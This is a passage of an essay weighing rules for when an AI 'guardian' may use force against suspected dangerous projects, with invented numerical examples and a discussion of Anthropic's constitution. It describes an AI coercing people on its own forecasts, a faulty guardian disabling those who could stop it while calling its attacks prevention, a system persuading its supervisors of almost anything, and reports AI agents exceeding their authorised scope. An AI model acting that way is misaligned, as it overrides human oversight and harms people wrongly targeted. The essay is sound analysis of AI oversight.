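| Strict Caroline | Attacks with no visible last step | A few people whose tests or bluffs look like attacks | Usually, but perhaps only within minutes |
| Last window | Accidents, and attackers who hide their decision | People who would have changed their minds | Only in part |
| Expected harm | Dangers that it rates too low | Many harmless people whom it rates slightly too high | No |
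| Prior authorisation | Fast attacks, and cases that the body wrongly rejects | People whom the body wrongly condemns | Yes, if the body has its own evidence |
| No coercion on its own judgment | Whatever people fail to stop after a warning | Nobody directly, though people may act on false alarms | There is no such trigger |

The strict Caroline standard permits force only in response to an event, such as a technician loading a pathogen into a sprayer or a program starting to copy itself onto other people's servers. If an AI guardian used force without such an event, everyone would know that it had malfunctioned or broken its rule. This advantage matters more for a machine than for a government. Under an expected-harm rule, a faulty guardian and a brilliant one could look the same from outside, since both would attack people who seemed harmless and claim to have foreseen a disaster.

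The last-window test is harder to check because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the attacker has made an irrevocable decision or whether the guardian could still stop the attack later. The latter depends on abilities that perhaps only the guardian and its designers understand. The test also fails to prevent accidents. A careless company about to release an unsafe AI has not decided to attack anyone, so the guardian would have to let it proceed.

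A guardian that weighed expected harm could deal with accidents and hidden weapons, and if its estimates were perfect, it would do the least damage overall. But it would rely on its own estimates, and a small error could condemn thousands of people. Under a rule like Bostrom's 1 per cent policy, a prisoner could hardly prove that his chance of destroying a city was only half of 1 per cent.

Prior authorisation, which Buchanan and Keohane proposed for states, leaves the decision to humans. It works badly if the human supervisors see only what the guardian chooses to present. A system more intelligent than its supervisors might persuade them of almost anything, so they would need inspectors who could visit a site and report independently. They would also need to answer quickly, which a committee could not do during an attack that lasts seconds.

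Forbidding a guardian to coerce anyone on its own judgment is the safest choice if the guardian is faulty, but it gives up most of the protection that a good guardian could provide. People might ignore its warnings, argue about them or lack the means to act. After several false alarms, they might stop listening.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guardian watches 10,000 research projects, of which 10 are dangerous. If it acts on early forecasts, it stops 9 of the dangerous projects and about 100 harmless ones. If it waits for an observable step towards an attack, it stops 8 dangerous projects and about 1 harmless one.

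| Rule | Dangerous projects stopped | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects hit | Share of targets that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 9 | 1 | about 100 | about 8% |
| Observable step | 8 | 2 | about 1 | about 89% |

The early forecasts clear about 99 per cent of the harmless projects. But dangerous projects, like wars, are rare, so the forecasts still flag about 11 harmless projects for every dangerous one.

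Acting early means stopping one more dangerous project and wrongly attacking 99 more harmless ones. It does less harm only if failing to stop that one project is worse than 99 wrongful attacks. Suppose each wrongful attack kills 10 innocent people, or 990 in total. If the dangerous project would kill 200 people, the guardian should wait. If it would kill 100,000, acting early saves far more lives than it takes.

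A supporter of the fixed rule could object that deaths the guardian causes are worse than deaths it fails to prevent. Counting them as ten times worse would raise the break-even point from 990 deaths to 9,900. That would protect people from attack in many cases, but it would not change the answer when a missed threat could kill millions.

### If a miss could end humanity

The strict rule is hardest to defend when a missed project could cause extinction. If the project might kill all eight billion people alive, 990 deaths are outweighed once the chance of extinction exceeds about 1 in 8 million, which nobody can tell from zero. A guardian that followed this calculation could therefore attack almost anyone, though the strict rule might lead it to let humanity die to spare a hundred laboratories.

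The calculation leaves out projects that the guardian misses even when it acts early. The next table shows humanity's chance of survival under each rule, assuming each missed project has the same independent chance of causing extinction.

| Chance that a missed project causes extinction | Survival if the guardian acts early (1 miss) | Survival if it waits (2 misses) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | about 98% |
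| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Acting early helps most in the middle of the table. If every missed project were certain to cause extinction, both rules would fail, and only a rule that missed no projects would help. The size of the danger therefore does not justify early force by itself. Someone also has to show that early force would reduce the danger enough to be worthwhile.

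Wrongful attacks may also carry a risk of extinction. Some of the harmless projects might belong to nuclear powers, which could mistake an attack on a laboratory for the start of a war. If a missed project has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, acting early raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point. The 99 extra wrongful attacks would cancel that gain if each had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that ended humanity.

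The figures above assume that the guardian works as intended, but it might be the greatest danger. A faulty guardian with permission to act on its own forecasts could disable every laboratory, army and power station that might be used to stop it, and could describe each attack as prevention. The risk of extinction can therefore be a reason for a strict rule as well as against one.

### Combining the rules

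A guardian could respond to early evidence about a project with mild, reversible measures and keep force for later. Bostrom suggests one such measure, keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment. The guardian could also ask for an explanation, inspect the project, or briefly freeze a delivery of chemicals or computer chips.

Suppose the guardian places a temporary hold on all 109 projects its early forecasts pick out, and human inspectors visit them. The inspectors recognise 6 of the 9 dangerous projects but wrongly judge 2 of the 100 harmless ones dangerous, and a human authority authorises force against these 8. Four dangerous projects remain, including the one the forecasts missed. If waiting for an observable step stops 80 per cent of them, as it did before, the guardian stops about 9.2 dangerous projects in total and uses force against about 3 harmless ones.

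On these numbers, the combined rule misses fewer dangerous projects than early force and leads to far fewer wrongful attacks. But the projects that deceive the inspectors may also be the best at hiding their last step. If the guardian caught only half of the remaining four, the total caught would fall to 8, no better than simply waiting. Holds might also alert guilty projects and lead them to hide.

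People could still learn from the inspections how accurate the guardian's forecasts were. If inspectors found nothing at 100 of 109 sites, people would know not to use an early forecast to justify anything more than a hold.

A hold is coercion, even if it is mild. Freezing a project for years amounts to closing it, and cutting off a hospital's electricity for an hour can kill people. Each hold should therefore end automatically after a few days unless a human institution extends it. The guardian would then have to persuade people to continue the hold, and their silence would count as a refusal. Owners should also receive compensation if their projects turn out to be harmless.

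The hardest case for this arrangement is an attack that leaves no time for authorisation. The designers could let the guardian interrupt an observable attack on its own, provided it does no more than is needed to stop the attack and preserves the evidence for investigators. This resembles the limit that Deeks and colleagues proposed for automated defences against cyberattacks. Under this rule, the guardian could block a launch command but could not destroy the attacker's country.

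Some catastrophes would still happen. A terrorist might release a virus without first taking any step the guardian could see, after a panel of humans had wrongly refused to act on the guardian's forecast. Harold Koh would let a state break the rule in such an emergency and answer for it in court, but the prospect of a verdict would not deter an AI system that nobody could stop.

### What Anthropic's constitution says

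In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Claude is a general assistant and has no mandate to prevent catastrophes by force, but the constitution addresses the similar question of what an AI system should do when it believes drastic action would prevent something terrible.

Claude's constitution comes closest to the standard that bans an AI from using coercion on its own judgment. It gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. If Claude disagrees with the people it works for, it should prefer cautious options, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over drastic unilateral action. The constitution also contains absolute prohibitions, including one against helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties. These prohibitions limit Claude's own conduct, so it must never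 help build a biological weapon, but it has no general duty to do whatever would prevent one from being built.

Some of Anthropic's reasons also apply to a guardian. Claude may lack context that would explain a suspicious situation, and someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. It may also reach a bad conclusion through steps that each look reasonable, and many copies could repeat the error. Anthropic accepts that its approach will lead to a worse outcome if Claude is ever right to want to act alone, but argues that people cannot yet verify an AI system's motives and reasoning well enough to risk letting it do so.

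A written rule also needs controls that work when the system breaks it, because AI agents exceeded their authorised scope several times in 2026, most notably when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust between people and AI improves. A guardian could earn more freedom in the same way, starting with warnings and short holds while inspectors checked its forecasts. But a good record on common, minor dangers would be weak evidence of its judgment in a rare crisis that could end humanity, where early force is most tempting.
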